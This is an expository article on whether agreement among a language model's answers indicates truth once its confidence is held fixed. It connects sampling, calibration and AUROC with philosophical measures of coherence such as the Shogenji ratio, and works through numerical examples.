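# Whether a language model's self-consistency indicates truth once individual confidence is controlled

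## What do consistency and confidence mean for a language model's answers?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns from a huge body of writing which words tend to follow which, and its developers usually train it further to answer questions. A model can give different answers to the same question, and its answers to related questions can conflict. Machine-learning researchers call agreement among answers self-consistency, and people often take it as a sign of truth. But self-consistency tends to accompany confidence. If a model repeats an answer mainly because it assigns that answer a high probability, someone who already knows the probability learns little from the repetition.

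Suppose a user asks a language model about an obscure nineteenth-century engineer. The model answers, with 80% confidence in each claim, that he grew up in Glasgow, served his apprenticeship in a Clyde shipyard and went on to design marine engines. For a second engineer, the model gives the same answers at the same confidence, except that he served his apprenticeship with a bookbinder in Lisbon. Because all six claims carry the same confidence, it is not obvious that the first biography deserves more trust, although its claims fit together better and most readers would trust it more. A model with no information about the first man could have produced his story from the general pattern that Glasgow boys who became marine engineers started in shipyards.

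### Where the question comes from

Philosophers asked whether consistency indicates truth long before language models existed. Coherentism, a position in epistemology (the study of knowledge and justified belief), holds that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, not by resting on self-evident truths or raw observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the standard worry, known as the isolation objection, that fit is internal to a system of beliefs, so it is unclear why it should indicate what the outside world is like.

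In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis described several unreliable witnesses who tell the same story without having influenced one another. He argued that they are probably telling the truth, because false witnesses could have picked any of a great many stories and would be very unlikely to all pick the same one by chance. Lewis thought agreement helps only if each report has at least some credibility of its own. In a 1985 book, Laurence BonJour accepted the case but rejected this condition. He argued that enough agreement among independent witnesses points to truth-telling even if no single report has any credibility to begin with. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* notes that BonJour did not think coherence was the whole of justification.

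The two men disagreed about individual strength, which is how probable or well supported a claim is apart from its relations to other claims. Individual strength remained central for later epistemologists, who call coherence truth-conducive if, other things equal, a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. The credibility of each source must be among the things held equal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, since otherwise a less coherent set could be more likely to be true simply because more reliable people reported it. In this debate, a source's reliability is how much more likely it is to assert a claim when the claim is true than when it is false.

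In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency decoding, in which a model works through a problem several times and returns its most common answer (*Certainty robustness*, 2026). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) lists other uses for agreement among answers: routing questions between models, choosing how many samples to draw, and deciding when a system should decline to answer. Majority voting helps if the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. The other uses require a closer link between agreement and accuracy. For example, a system that declines to answer when agreement is low relies on the chance of being right rising with the size of the majority.

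### How one question gets several answers

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding program samples one token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so two runs that differ at the first word may end in different claims.

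Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probability distribution before the program draws a token. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model gives Glasgow 60%, Edinburgh 30% and Dundee 10% at a temperature of 1, the figures become about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the samples agree almost perfectly whether or not the answer is correct.

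Agreement therefore depends partly on sampling settings, and researchers choose different ones. Ding analysed runs of 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 samples at 0.5. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared each answer with three further samples, using a temperature of 0.8 for one model and the provider's default for another whose temperature can't be set. Agreement percentages from these studies are not directly comparable.

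### Four kinds of consistency

In machine learning, "self-consistency" usually means sample agreement, the share of repeated samples on one question that give the most common answer. If 45 of 50 samples name Glasgow, agreement is 0.9. Even random guessing produces agreement of about 0.25 on a question with four options, though this falls to near zero with a thousand possible answers. Free-text answers must first be grouped, because "Glasgow" and "the city of Glasgow" should count as one answer. Meyer and colleagues match normalised strings against a list of aliases, and Matta and colleagues use a language model as a judge to group replies by meaning.

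Sampling a model fifty times with one wording doesn't test whether its answer would stay the same with another. A model might reply Glasgow every time to "Where did he grow up?" and Edinburgh every time to "In which city did he spend his childhood?", so that its samples agree perfectly within each wording but its answer changes between them. Confidence can also change with wording. When Meyer and colleagues held a model's answers fixed and reworded only the request for a confidence, the reported confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers.

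Answers to different questions may also contradict one another. A logical contradiction is easy to see, as when a model says that an engineer grew up in Glasgow and also that he never set foot in Scotland. Probabilistic contradictions are harder to spot, because each number can look reasonable alone. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) looks for them by asking for each number in a separate call and checking the results against the law of total probability. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a source is careful, a 90% chance that a claim is true if the source is careful, and a 50% chance if it is careless. Those figures imply that the claim has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%, chance of being true overall. If the model's direct answer is 60%, the four numbers are inconsistent, though the check alone cannot show which is wrong.

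Potash also put some items in three wordings to distinguish contradiction from instability. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same average gap between the direct and the composed answer, about six or seven percentage points for a probability near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging over several wordings would remove much of the problem. More of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings, and asking again does not remove that part. The uncertainty ranges for the persistent part of each model's gap overlap, so the contrast between these two models is tentative, but contradiction and instability are different faults. Cross-question consistency is the general term for how well answers to related questions, or to rewordings of one question, fit together.

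Coherence is the degree to which claims support one another. The bookbinder biography contains no contradictions, but its claims don't support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a suspect who was at the scene of a robbery, owns the type of gun that the robber carried and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these claims follows logically from the other two, but each is more probable if the others are true. Lewis defined coherence in roughly this way, and epistemologists have since proposed several competing numerical measures. Statisticians also call a set of probabilities "coherent" when it obeys the axioms of probability, and Potash uses the word in that sense. A model could pass every test of this second kind of coherence even if its claims were unrelated.

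### Four measures of confidence

Confidence is a measured stand-in for individual strength. The most direct measure is token probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out that this is the probability that certain words come next, not the probability that a proposition is true. A claim with many natural phrasings therefore has its probability split among them, which makes each phrasing look weak.

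A stated percentage is the confidence a model reports when asked. Meyer and colleagues had the model give its answer and the percentage together, while Matta and colleagues asked for the percentage afterwards. This method works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. However, the percentage is itself generated text, so it may reflect a learned way of talking more than any internal uncertainty.

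P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being true. Researchers usually measure it by showing the model its answer, asking whether it is true or false, and comparing the probabilities of those two words as the next token. If "True" gets 54%, "False" gets 18% and other words share the rest, P(True) is 54/(54 + 18), or 75%. Hofweber and colleagues define how strongly a model believes something by a very similar ratio, which counts all forms of assent and dissent instead of just the two words. They concede that this ratio captures only the belief a model reveals in its answers and would fail for a model that lies. Meyer and colleagues also use the name P(True), but they had no access to token probabilities, so theirs is a number that the model reported in a second call. This makes it similar to the stated percentage.

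A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, rather than its words, to estimate the probability that a claim is true. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) describes a version by Burns and colleagues that is trained without claims labelled true or false. Let q be the probe's output for a claim and q′ its output for the negation. Training minimises (q + q′ − 1)² + min(q, q′)². The first term is zero when the two outputs sum to one. The second is small only when at least one output is close to zero, which rules out returning 50% for every claim. Training therefore builds one kind of consistency into the probe's measure of confidence, which matters when the probe is used to hold confidence fixed.

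Sample agreement is hard to assign to either list. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) treats it as an estimate of the probability that a model puts on its most frequent answer, and so as a form of confidence. As Matta and colleagues explain, this assumes that a model's credence (its degree of belief that an answer is correct) matches its sampling distribution (how often it produces the answer). Samples vary because they are drawn at random, and the variation reflects uncertainty about the world only if the two distributions match. Research on self-consistency usually makes this assumption without stating it.

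### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 claims a confidence of 80% each, 40 of them are true. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score places a random correct answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, if three correct answers have confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong answers have 70% and 50%, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

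Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or the reverse. Matta and colleagues give the example of a constant predictor. A model that is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. If the model attaches 80% to every claim about the two engineers, equal confidence is no evidence that the claims are equally strong. The claims in the shipyard biography might be individually stronger, and its consistency would then look informative only because the confidence measure was poor.

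A model's stated confidence sometimes predicts very well whether its answer is correct. On 99 trivia questions, Meyer and colleagues found that stated percentages reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5, although these figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. Scores that high leave little room for consistency to improve the prediction. The incremental value of consistency is how much better an evaluator can predict correctness after adding it to a predictor that already uses confidence.

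### What "more likely to be true" can mean

Two groups of biographies can have the same share of true claims but different numbers of entirely correct biographies. Suppose ten biographies each make three claims that fit together, ten others each make three that do not, and 80% confidence is accurate for every claim. If the claims in each biography in the first group are either all true or all false, eight biographies are entirely right and two are entirely wrong. In the second group the errors are scattered, so that five biographies are entirely right, four contain one error and one contains two.

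| Outcome | Claims that fit | Claims that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims are true | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| A given claim, such as the childhood home, is true | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average share of claims that are true | 80% | 80% |
| At least two of the three claims are true | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

A reader who needs the whole biography to be right should prefer the biographies whose claims fit together. The fit doesn't help a reader who only wants to know where the man grew up, and a reader who would settle for a mostly correct biography does slightly better with the ones whose claims don't fit. These numbers are invented, and real ones could differ. For example, claims that fit together might be true 90% of the time when the stated confidence is 80%, and consistency would then provide information about each claim beyond the stated confidence.

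Epistemologists and researchers who test language models tend to study different rows of this table. Epistemologists usually define truth-conduciveness in terms of the first row, the probability that all the claims are true together. Experiments on sample agreement mostly score one answer to one question, which is the second row. Checks of longer texts count claims. Meyer and colleagues, for example, compared 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia and found 83 supported, five contradicted and 12 that could not be settled from the article. Applying a result about one of these outcomes to another requires further argument.

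## If the probability of each claim is fixed, what can coherence still tell us?

Suppose the 80% figures for the three claims about the engineer from Glasgow are exactly right. Coherence can then affect only how likely the claims are to be true or false together, and probability theory shows how large that effect can be.

### From individual probabilities to a joint probability

The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure of coherence in 1999. The Shogenji ratio divides the probability that all the claims in a set are true by the product of their individual probabilities. For two claims, A and B, it is:

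S(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

The ratio P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)) simplifies to P(A | B) / P(A), because P(A and B) equals P(B) × P(A | B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. The ratio is therefore the factor by which learning B multiplies the probability of A, and it stays the same if the two claims swap places. It equals 1 when the claims are independent, is above 1 when each makes the other more probable, and is below 1 when each makes the other less probable.

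Multiplying both sides of the definition by the individual probabilities gives an identity that holds for any number of claims:

P(A₁ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × … × P(Aₙ) × S(A₁, …, Aₙ)

Shogenji calls the product of the individual probabilities the total individual strength of the set. In the engineer example, this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. If the claims are independent, the joint probability is also 0.512. A ratio of 1.25 would raise it to 0.64. When the individual probabilities are fixed, a higher ratio means a higher joint probability by arithmetic alone.

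The individual probabilities also limit the joint probability. The three claims can't all be true more often than any single one is, so their joint probability is at most 0.8. Each claim is false 20% of the time, so at least one is false no more than 60% of the time, and the joint probability is at least 0.4. In general, the joint probability of n claims is at most the smallest individual probability. It is at least the sum of the individual probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that figure is negative. The range widens as a text gets longer. Ten claims at 0.8 each can have a joint probability anywhere from 0 to 0.8, and it is about 0.107 if they are independent.

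The table shows the engineer's three claims at the ceiling, under independence and at the floor.

| | True or false together | Independent | Never two false at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shogenji ratio | 1.56 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Probability that all three are true | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.4 |
| Probability that exactly two are true | 0 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| Probability that exactly one is true | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Probability that none is true | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0 |
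| Expected number of true claims | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The last row is constant because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the quantities are related. If a true claim scores one and a false claim scores zero, each claim contributes 0.8 to the expected total. Coherence can change whether errors occur together, but not how many there are on average.

The probability that two claims, A and B, are both false is 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A and B). If P(A) and P(B) are fixed and coherence raises the probability that both claims are true, it also raises the probability that both are false by the same amount. A reader who finds coherence reassuring can easily miss the second effect.

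### What one check can reveal about another claim

When claims tend to be true or false together, checking some of them helps us judge the rest. For example, two claims might each have a probability of 0.7 and a joint probability of 0.65. If a fact-checker confirms the first, the probability of the second rises to 0.65/0.7, or about 0.93. If the first is false, the probability of the second falls to 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. If the claims were independent, their joint probability would be 0.49, and the second would stay at 0.7 in either case.

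Suppose the fact-checker can check only the first claim and must then guess whether the second is true. In the coherent case, she should accept the second claim if the first is true and reject it if the first is false. She will be right when both are true (65% of the time) and when both are false (25%), for a total of 90%. If the claims are independent, she should accept the second claim whatever she finds, and she will be right 70% of the time.

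Before the check, the second claim still has a probability of 0.7, which is the average of the two possible results, 0.93 and 0.17, weighted by how likely each is. If a shipyard's register confirmed the engineer's apprenticeship, his Glasgow childhood would become more probable, because many apprentices lived near their work. Noticing that a Glasgow childhood and a Clyde apprenticeship go well together wouldn't make it more probable if that connection was already factored into the 80%.

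### The detective and the twin

In 1994 the philosophers Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes their example. A detective has good evidence that Dunnit committed a murder, including a motive and several credible witnesses who say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says she saw Dunnit two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him.

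The belief about the twin removes the conflict, so the detective's beliefs are now more coherent. But she also has one more belief that could be false. The probability that all her beliefs are true is now the probability that the original ones are all true multiplied by the probability of the new one given the original ones. If those probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the joint probability would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. It must fall unless the original beliefs make the new one certain. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence by itself is not truth-conducive.

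The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler case, in which one source says that Tweety is a bird, another says that Tweety cannot fly, and a third says that Tweety is a penguin. The third claim explains how the first two can both be true. Invented numbers show what happens to the Shogenji ratio. Suppose that of 1,000 animals, 200 are birds, 500 cannot fly, ten are flightless birds and five of those ten are penguins. If Tweety is a random animal from this group, then:

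| Claims | Total individual strength | Shogenji ratio | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, cannot fly | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Bird, cannot fly, penguin | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0005 | 10 | 0.005 |

Adding the penguin claim multiplies the ratio by 100 but divides the total individual strength by 200, so the joint probability halves. Klein and Warfield's arithmetic is correct, but philosophers have disputed whether a fall in joint probability counts against coherence.

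Merricks accepts the arithmetic but thinks the probability of the whole set is the wrong measure of justification. If a set had to become more probable as a whole to become better justified, nobody could improve the justification of their beliefs by adding new evidence to them. The safest way to avoid all false belief would be to believe almost nothing. Merricks therefore proposes judging beliefs one at a time. Adding the twin to the other evidence makes it more probable that Dunnit committed the murder, and it makes none of the original beliefs less probable. By this standard, he says, the story supports the coherentist. Klein and Warfield disagreed in their reply, *No help for the coherentist* (1996).

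Merricks is right that people usually want to know whether a particular belief is true. However, his comparison takes the twin's existence as given, just as the fact-checker's calculation took the first claim as confirmed. New information about the twin should raise the detective's confidence that Dunnit is guilty. Once she has accounted for that information, the fact that her beliefs now fit together gives her no reason to raise her confidence further. The example shows that evidence for one belief can support another, but not that coherence adds anything when the probability of each belief is fixed.

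### Shogenji's reply and the charge of triviality

In *Is Coherence Truth-Conducive?* (1999), Shogenji replied to Klein and Warfield that their comparison mixes the effect of coherence with the effect of individual strength. Olsson's *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive* (2001) quotes his example of a very cautious person who believes only that some rocks are heavier than others, that some animals sleep sometimes, and that someone somewhere is humming a tune. Her beliefs are very likely all true, although they are unrelated. Medical science as a whole is highly coherent, yet it almost certainly contains errors. The cautious person's beliefs are more likely to all be true because they are so unspecific that each is nearly certain. Shogenji concluded that a fair test should compare only sets with the same total individual strength. Under that condition, the identity guarantees that the set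 with the higher ratio has the higher joint probability.

Olsson shows that the problem of strength also arises for sets of the same size. Two tautologies (statements that are true by logic alone) have a joint probability of 1 and a Shogenji ratio of 1. Two equivalent statements with a probability of 1/10 each have a joint probability of 1/10 but a ratio of 10. Without Shogenji's condition, his ratio would rank the less probable pair as more coherent.

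But the condition also excludes the case that started the argument. When the detective adds the belief about the twin, she multiplies the set's total individual strength by that belief's probability. The strength can stay the same only if the new belief is certain or the probabilities of her other beliefs rise to compensate. Klein and Warfield compared the original set with the enlarged one at fixed probabilities, so Shogenji's test does not apply to their comparison.

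Two sets of claims can also have the same total strength, meaning the same product of probabilities, even if their individual probabilities differ. For example, a pair of claims with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has the same product, 0.36, as a pair with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6, but the expected number of true claims is 1.3 for the first pair and 1.2 for the second. Isolating the effect of coherence on single claims therefore requires fixing each probability, not just the product.

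Shogenji defended his condition with another example. Bill believes on a hunch that someone somewhere is humming a tune. Later he hears humming and comes to believe that Arnold is humming Schoenberg's *Transfigured Night* in his study. The hunch is more likely to be true than the belief based on hearing, but this doesn't show that hearing is a poor guide to truth, because the second belief is much more specific. Shogenji inferred that any test of whether a property of beliefs is linked to truth should hold the strength of the beliefs fixed.

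Olsson replies that one example can't establish a general rule. Holding strength fixed would make no sense if strength itself were being tested. He thinks the same problem affects the Shogenji ratio, because its denominator is total individual strength, which makes strength part of coherence as Shogenji defines it. Similarly, he says, a trial of a blood-pressure drug should keep patients' diets the same, but a study of how a whole way of life affects blood pressure should not, because diet is part of a way of life.

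Olsson's objection is a good one if the question is whether more coherent sets are generally more likely to be true. The tautologies show that they aren't. But we can also ask what coherence adds when we already know how strong each claim is, and answering that requires holding strength fixed. Similarly, a doctor who wanted to know what exercise contributes beyond diet would compare people who eat the same food.

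Even for this narrower question, Shogenji's result follows directly from the definition of the ratio. If the total individual strength of every set is 0.512, the ratio is the joint probability divided by 0.512, so ranking sets by their ratio is the same as ranking them by how likely they are to be entirely true. The guarantee does not carry over to every other measure of coherence. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) makes a similar point about a measure that equates coherence with joint probability. Such a measure passes the unrestricted test of truth-conduciveness automatically, which Olsson takes as a sign that the test is faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns that each additional thing held fixed makes it easier for a measure to pass, until coherence is truth-conducive by definition.

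The identity is still useful when someone can judge how claims are related without already knowing their joint probability. A historian who knows how Clyde shipyards recruited apprentices can estimate how much more likely a shipyard apprenticeship was for a Glasgow boy than for boys in general. She can then multiply the individual probabilities together and by that factor to get the joint probability. The added information comes from her knowledge of shipyards, and the identity is only the rule for combining it with the individual probabilities.

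None of this is enough to defend coherentism, which needs coherence to help justify beliefs. When the individual probabilities are fixed, coherence does not change the probability of any belief, and those probabilities have to come from something other than coherence. Shogenji did not claim otherwise. Olsson notes that Shogenji used the fixed-strength test as part of his criticism of Klein and Warfield, and that he ultimately held that truth-conduciveness should be judged belief by belief. Merricks uses the same standard, but Shogenji reached the opposite conclusion, that coherence "has no bearing on the truth of individual beliefs".

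### What the fixed probabilities have to include

Klein and Warfield calculate the probability of a set of propositions considered apart from anyone who believes them. In another reply to them, *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, Cross (1999) argues that their result therefore does not count against BonJour's theory, which is about beliefs that an actual person holds. The theory requires that those beliefs stay coherent over time and that the person have grounds for regarding many of their spontaneous observations as reliable. On this view, the relevant probability is the probability that the beliefs are true given that the person holds them.

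Adding a proposition to a set can never make the whole set more probable on the same evidence, but adding a belief can, because the belief may come with new evidence. Olsson (2018) gives an example in *Bayesian Epistemology*. After a robbery, one witness reports that Dunnit drove away from the scene at high speed, and another reports that he owns the right type of gun. A third then reports that he deposited a large sum of money the next day. The witnesses are fairly reliable and have not influenced one another, and the detective believes all three. Her third belief adds a risk of error, but the third report is also evidence that Dunnit is the robber, and so indirectly that the first two reports are true. With suitable numbers, this added support outweighs the added risk, and the three beliefs given all three reports are more probable than the first two beliefs given only the first two reports.

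The product identity holds both before and after the reports come in, as long as every number in it is based on the same evidence. Olsson's other objection to Shogenji in 2001 was that fixing individual strength before the reports does not determine the joint probability after them. An evaluator holding individual strength fixed therefore has to know what evidence the numbers are based on.

If 0.8 is the true probability of each claim given everything known, it already includes any support from the other claims and reports. Coherence can then affect only how likely the claims are to be true or false together. If 0.8 instead reflects one report taken alone, it leaves out the other reports, and their agreement may raise the claim's probability above 0.8. A language model's stated confidence could be either kind of number, since its 80% for the shipyard apprenticeship may or may not reflect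 its answer about Glasgow.

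## How have epistemologists measured coherence?

The Shogenji ratio is one of several numerical measures of coherence, and philosophers disagree about which is best. The choice matters when separating coherence from confidence, because some measures go up when claims become individually more probable, even if the claims are unrelated.

### Five measures applied to two claims

*New Hope for Relative Overlap Measures of Coherence* (Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann, 2018) sorts the measures into three families. The Shogenji ratio belongs to a family based on departure from independence.

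Overlap measures compare the probability that all the claims are true with the probability that at least one is. Glass and Olsson independently proposed the simplest version in 2002:

O(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Overlap is 1 if the claims are equivalent and 0 if they can't all be true.

The remaining family averages how strongly the claims support one another. Its members differ in how they measure the support that one claim, E, gives to another, H. Branden Fitelson's measure, from 2003, compares how probable E is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false:

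[P(E | H) − P(E | not H)] / [P(E | H) + P(E | not H)]

The result ranges from −1 to 1. In 2007 Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs used the amount by which E raises the probability of H, which is P(H | E) − P(H). Roche's *Coherence and probability* (2013) uses P(H | E) alone, so his measure is the average probability of one claim given another.

Suppose two claims each have a probability of 0.6, and the probability that both are true is 0.5. The probability that at least one is true is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.7. If one claim is true, the other has a probability of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. If one is false, the other has a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The table compares this pair with two independent claims that also have a probability of 0.6 each.

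| Measure | Calculation for the related pair | Related pair | Independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shogenji ratio | 0.5 / 0.36 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Overlap (Glass and Olsson) | 0.5 / 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Mutual confirmation (Fitelson) | (0.83 − 0.25) / (0.83 + 0.25) | 0.54 | 0 |
| Difference in support (Douven and Meijs) | 0.83 − 0.6 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Average conditional probability | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.6 |

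All five measures rank the related pair higher, and they always agree on the ranking when the individual probabilities of the two claims are fixed. Only the joint probability can then vary. Raising it increases the Shogenji ratio, whose denominator stays the same. It also increases overlap, because P(A or B) falls as P(A and B) rises. Finally, it makes each claim more probable if the other is true and less probable if the other is false, which increases all three measures of support. An evaluator comparing pairs with the same individual probabilities can therefore use whichever measure is easiest to calculate.

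The measures can disagree when pairs of claims differ in individual probability. Two unrelated claims at 0.9 each have an average conditional probability (Roche's measure) of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.81/0.99, or 0.82, both higher than the values for the related pair at 0.6. The other three measures correctly give the unrelated pair their neutral values of 1, 0 and 0. Someone who used overlap or Roche's measure without controlling for individual probability could easily mistake confidence for coherence.

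### Three claims

Claims can be related as a set even when every pair of them is independent. Two fair coin tosses give an example with three claims: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two coins match. Each claim has a probability of 0.5, and any two are independent, but whether any two are true determines whether the third is. All three are true when both coins land heads, which happens 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for three independent claims. The Shogenji ratio for the set is therefore 2, even though it is 1 for every pair.

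The three measures of support, however, are sensitive to the connection, because they compare groups of claims as well as single ones. For three claims, each measure averages 12 values: six for one claim given another, three for one claim given the other two, and three for two claims given the remaining one. In the coin example, the first six values are 0 on Douven and Meijs's measure. Learning two claims raises the probability of the third from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5, and learning one claim raises the probability that the other two are both true from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. The average is (6 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25)/12, or about 0.19.

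The Shogenji ratio has the opposite fault, since it ignores how the claims are related in pairs. *New Hope for Shogenji's Coherence Measure* (Schupbach, 2009) illustrates this with a robbery committed by one of eight equally likely suspects. In one version, three witnesses say the robber was suspect 1, 2 or 3; 1, 2 or 4; and 1, 3 or 4. In the other, they say 1, 2 or 3; 1, 4 or 5; and 1, 6 or 7. Any two witnesses agree on two suspects in the first version but only one in the second, so the first set of reports seems to fit together better. But in both versions, each report has a probability of 3/8 and all three are true only if suspect 1 did it, so the Shogenji ratio is the same, (1/8)/(3/8)³, or about 2.37.

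Schupbach repairs the measure by taking the logarithm of the Shogenji ratio for every subset of two or more claims. He averages the results within each subset size, then across sizes. With equal weight for each size and base-10 logarithms, the first set of reports scores 0.31 and the second 0.16, where zero is neutral.

This repair matches the intuition, but the extra coherence doesn't make it more likely that all the reports are true. The two versions differ in how the errors are distributed. In the first, the probability that at least two witnesses are right is 1/2, and so is the probability that all three are wrong. In the second, both probabilities are 1/8.

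With three claims, most of the measures can even rank one set as more coherent than another that is more likely to be entirely true. The table below compares three sets in which every claim has a probability of 0.5. In the last set, out of 1,000 cases, all three claims are true in 244, exactly two are true in 384 (128 for each pair), and none is true in 372.

| | Independent claims | Coin claims | Claims linked in pairs |
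|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all three are true | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| Shogenji ratio | 1 | 2 | 1.95 |
| Overlap | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.389 |
| Mutual confirmation | 0 | 0.375 | 0.380 |
| Difference in support | 0 | 0.188 | 0.190 |
| Average conditional probability | 0.438 | 0.625 | 0.658 |
| Subset-averaged logarithm of the Shogenji ratio | 0 | 0.151 | 0.232 |

Only the Shogenji ratio ranks the coin claims above the linked ones, matching the order of their joint probabilities. The difference is small, but it shows that the other measures lack the ratio's guarantee at fixed strength. Schupbach acknowledges that averaging over subsets obscures the connection between his measure and truth when a set has more than two claims.

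He also objects to how the original ratio handles unrelated claims. Suppose the police hear that a murderer had a French accent, wore Coco Chanel shoes and drove a Renault. Adding the claim that someone's aunt has measles should make the set less coherent, but it leaves the Shogenji ratio unchanged, because the new claim multiplies the top and the bottom by the same probability. Schupbach's average with equal weights falls, but a version that gives more weight to larger subsets may not. The unchanged ratio is right for someone who wants to know how likely the claims are to all be true, because an unrelated claim adds its own risk of error without affecting how the others are related.

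### Choosing a measure by test cases

Philosophers usually test a measure on small invented cases where most people would agree which claims fit together better. Roche compares the five measures on several such cases, and the table gives his results.

| Case | Shogenji ratio | Overlap | Mutual confirmation | Difference in support | Average conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber and pickpocket | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
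| Rabbits, imperfect match | 0.9999 | 0.98 | −0.005 | −0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Rabbits, perfect match | 1.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Sword, whole city | 80.3 | 0.004 | 0.976 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Sword, one street | 9 | 0.82 | 0.976 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first case comes from Mark Siebel. Ten people are equally likely to have committed a murder. Six have committed both robbery and pickpocketing, two only robbery and two only pickpocketing. Siebel thinks that the claims "the murderer has committed robbery" and "the murderer has committed pickpocketing" are coherent, because the two groups largely coincide. Roche's measure also counts them as coherent, since each claim has a probability of 0.75 given the other, which is above the 0.5 that he treats as neutral. Measures based on probabilistic relevance count them as incoherent, because learning either claim lowers the probability of the other from 0.8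 to 0.75. Roche grants that relevance has some appeal, but he prefers to say that claims are maximally coherent when each entails the other. On the relevance view, two equivalent claims that are both certain would count as neutral, since neither can make the other more probable.

Relevance is the more useful measure when individual strength is held fixed. The probability that the two claims about the murderer are both true is 0.6, which is lower than the 0.64 for two unrelated claims at 0.8 each. Calling the first pair coherent may fit ordinary usage, but it isn't a sign that the pair is more likely to be true.

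Meijs objects to Fitelson's measure with the example of an island with 102 rabbits, 100 of which are grey and have two ears. If the remaining two are a grey rabbit with one ear and an albino with two, Fitelson's measure makes "this rabbit is grey" and "this rabbit has two ears" slightly incoherent. If the remaining two are both albinos with one ear, the same claims become maximally coherent. Such a large change is hard to defend when the two cases differ in only two rabbits.

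Douven and Meijs's sword case compares two sets of murder suspects, each with every suspect equally likely to be guilty. The first is a city of ten million people, of whom 1,059 are Japanese, 1,059 own a samurai sword, and nine are both Japanese and sword owners. The second is a street of 100 people, of whom ten are Japanese, ten own a samurai sword, and nine are both. "The murderer is Japanese" and "the murderer owns a samurai sword" seem to fit together much better on the street, yet the Shogenji ratio is higher for the city and Fitelson's measure is almost the same for both. But each claim is nearly a thousand times more probable on the street. The case therefore counts against the Shogenji ratio as an account of what people mean by coherence, but not as a measure of what coherence adds when each claim's probability is held fixed.

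Overlap also has trouble with the Tweety case. Adding a claim can't raise the numerator or lower the denominator, so it can never increase overlap, even when the new claim is that Tweety is a penguin. Koscholke and colleagues fix this by averaging overlap between groups of claims, just as the support measures average support. In a standard version of the case, adding the penguin claim then raises the score from 0.01 to 0.18.

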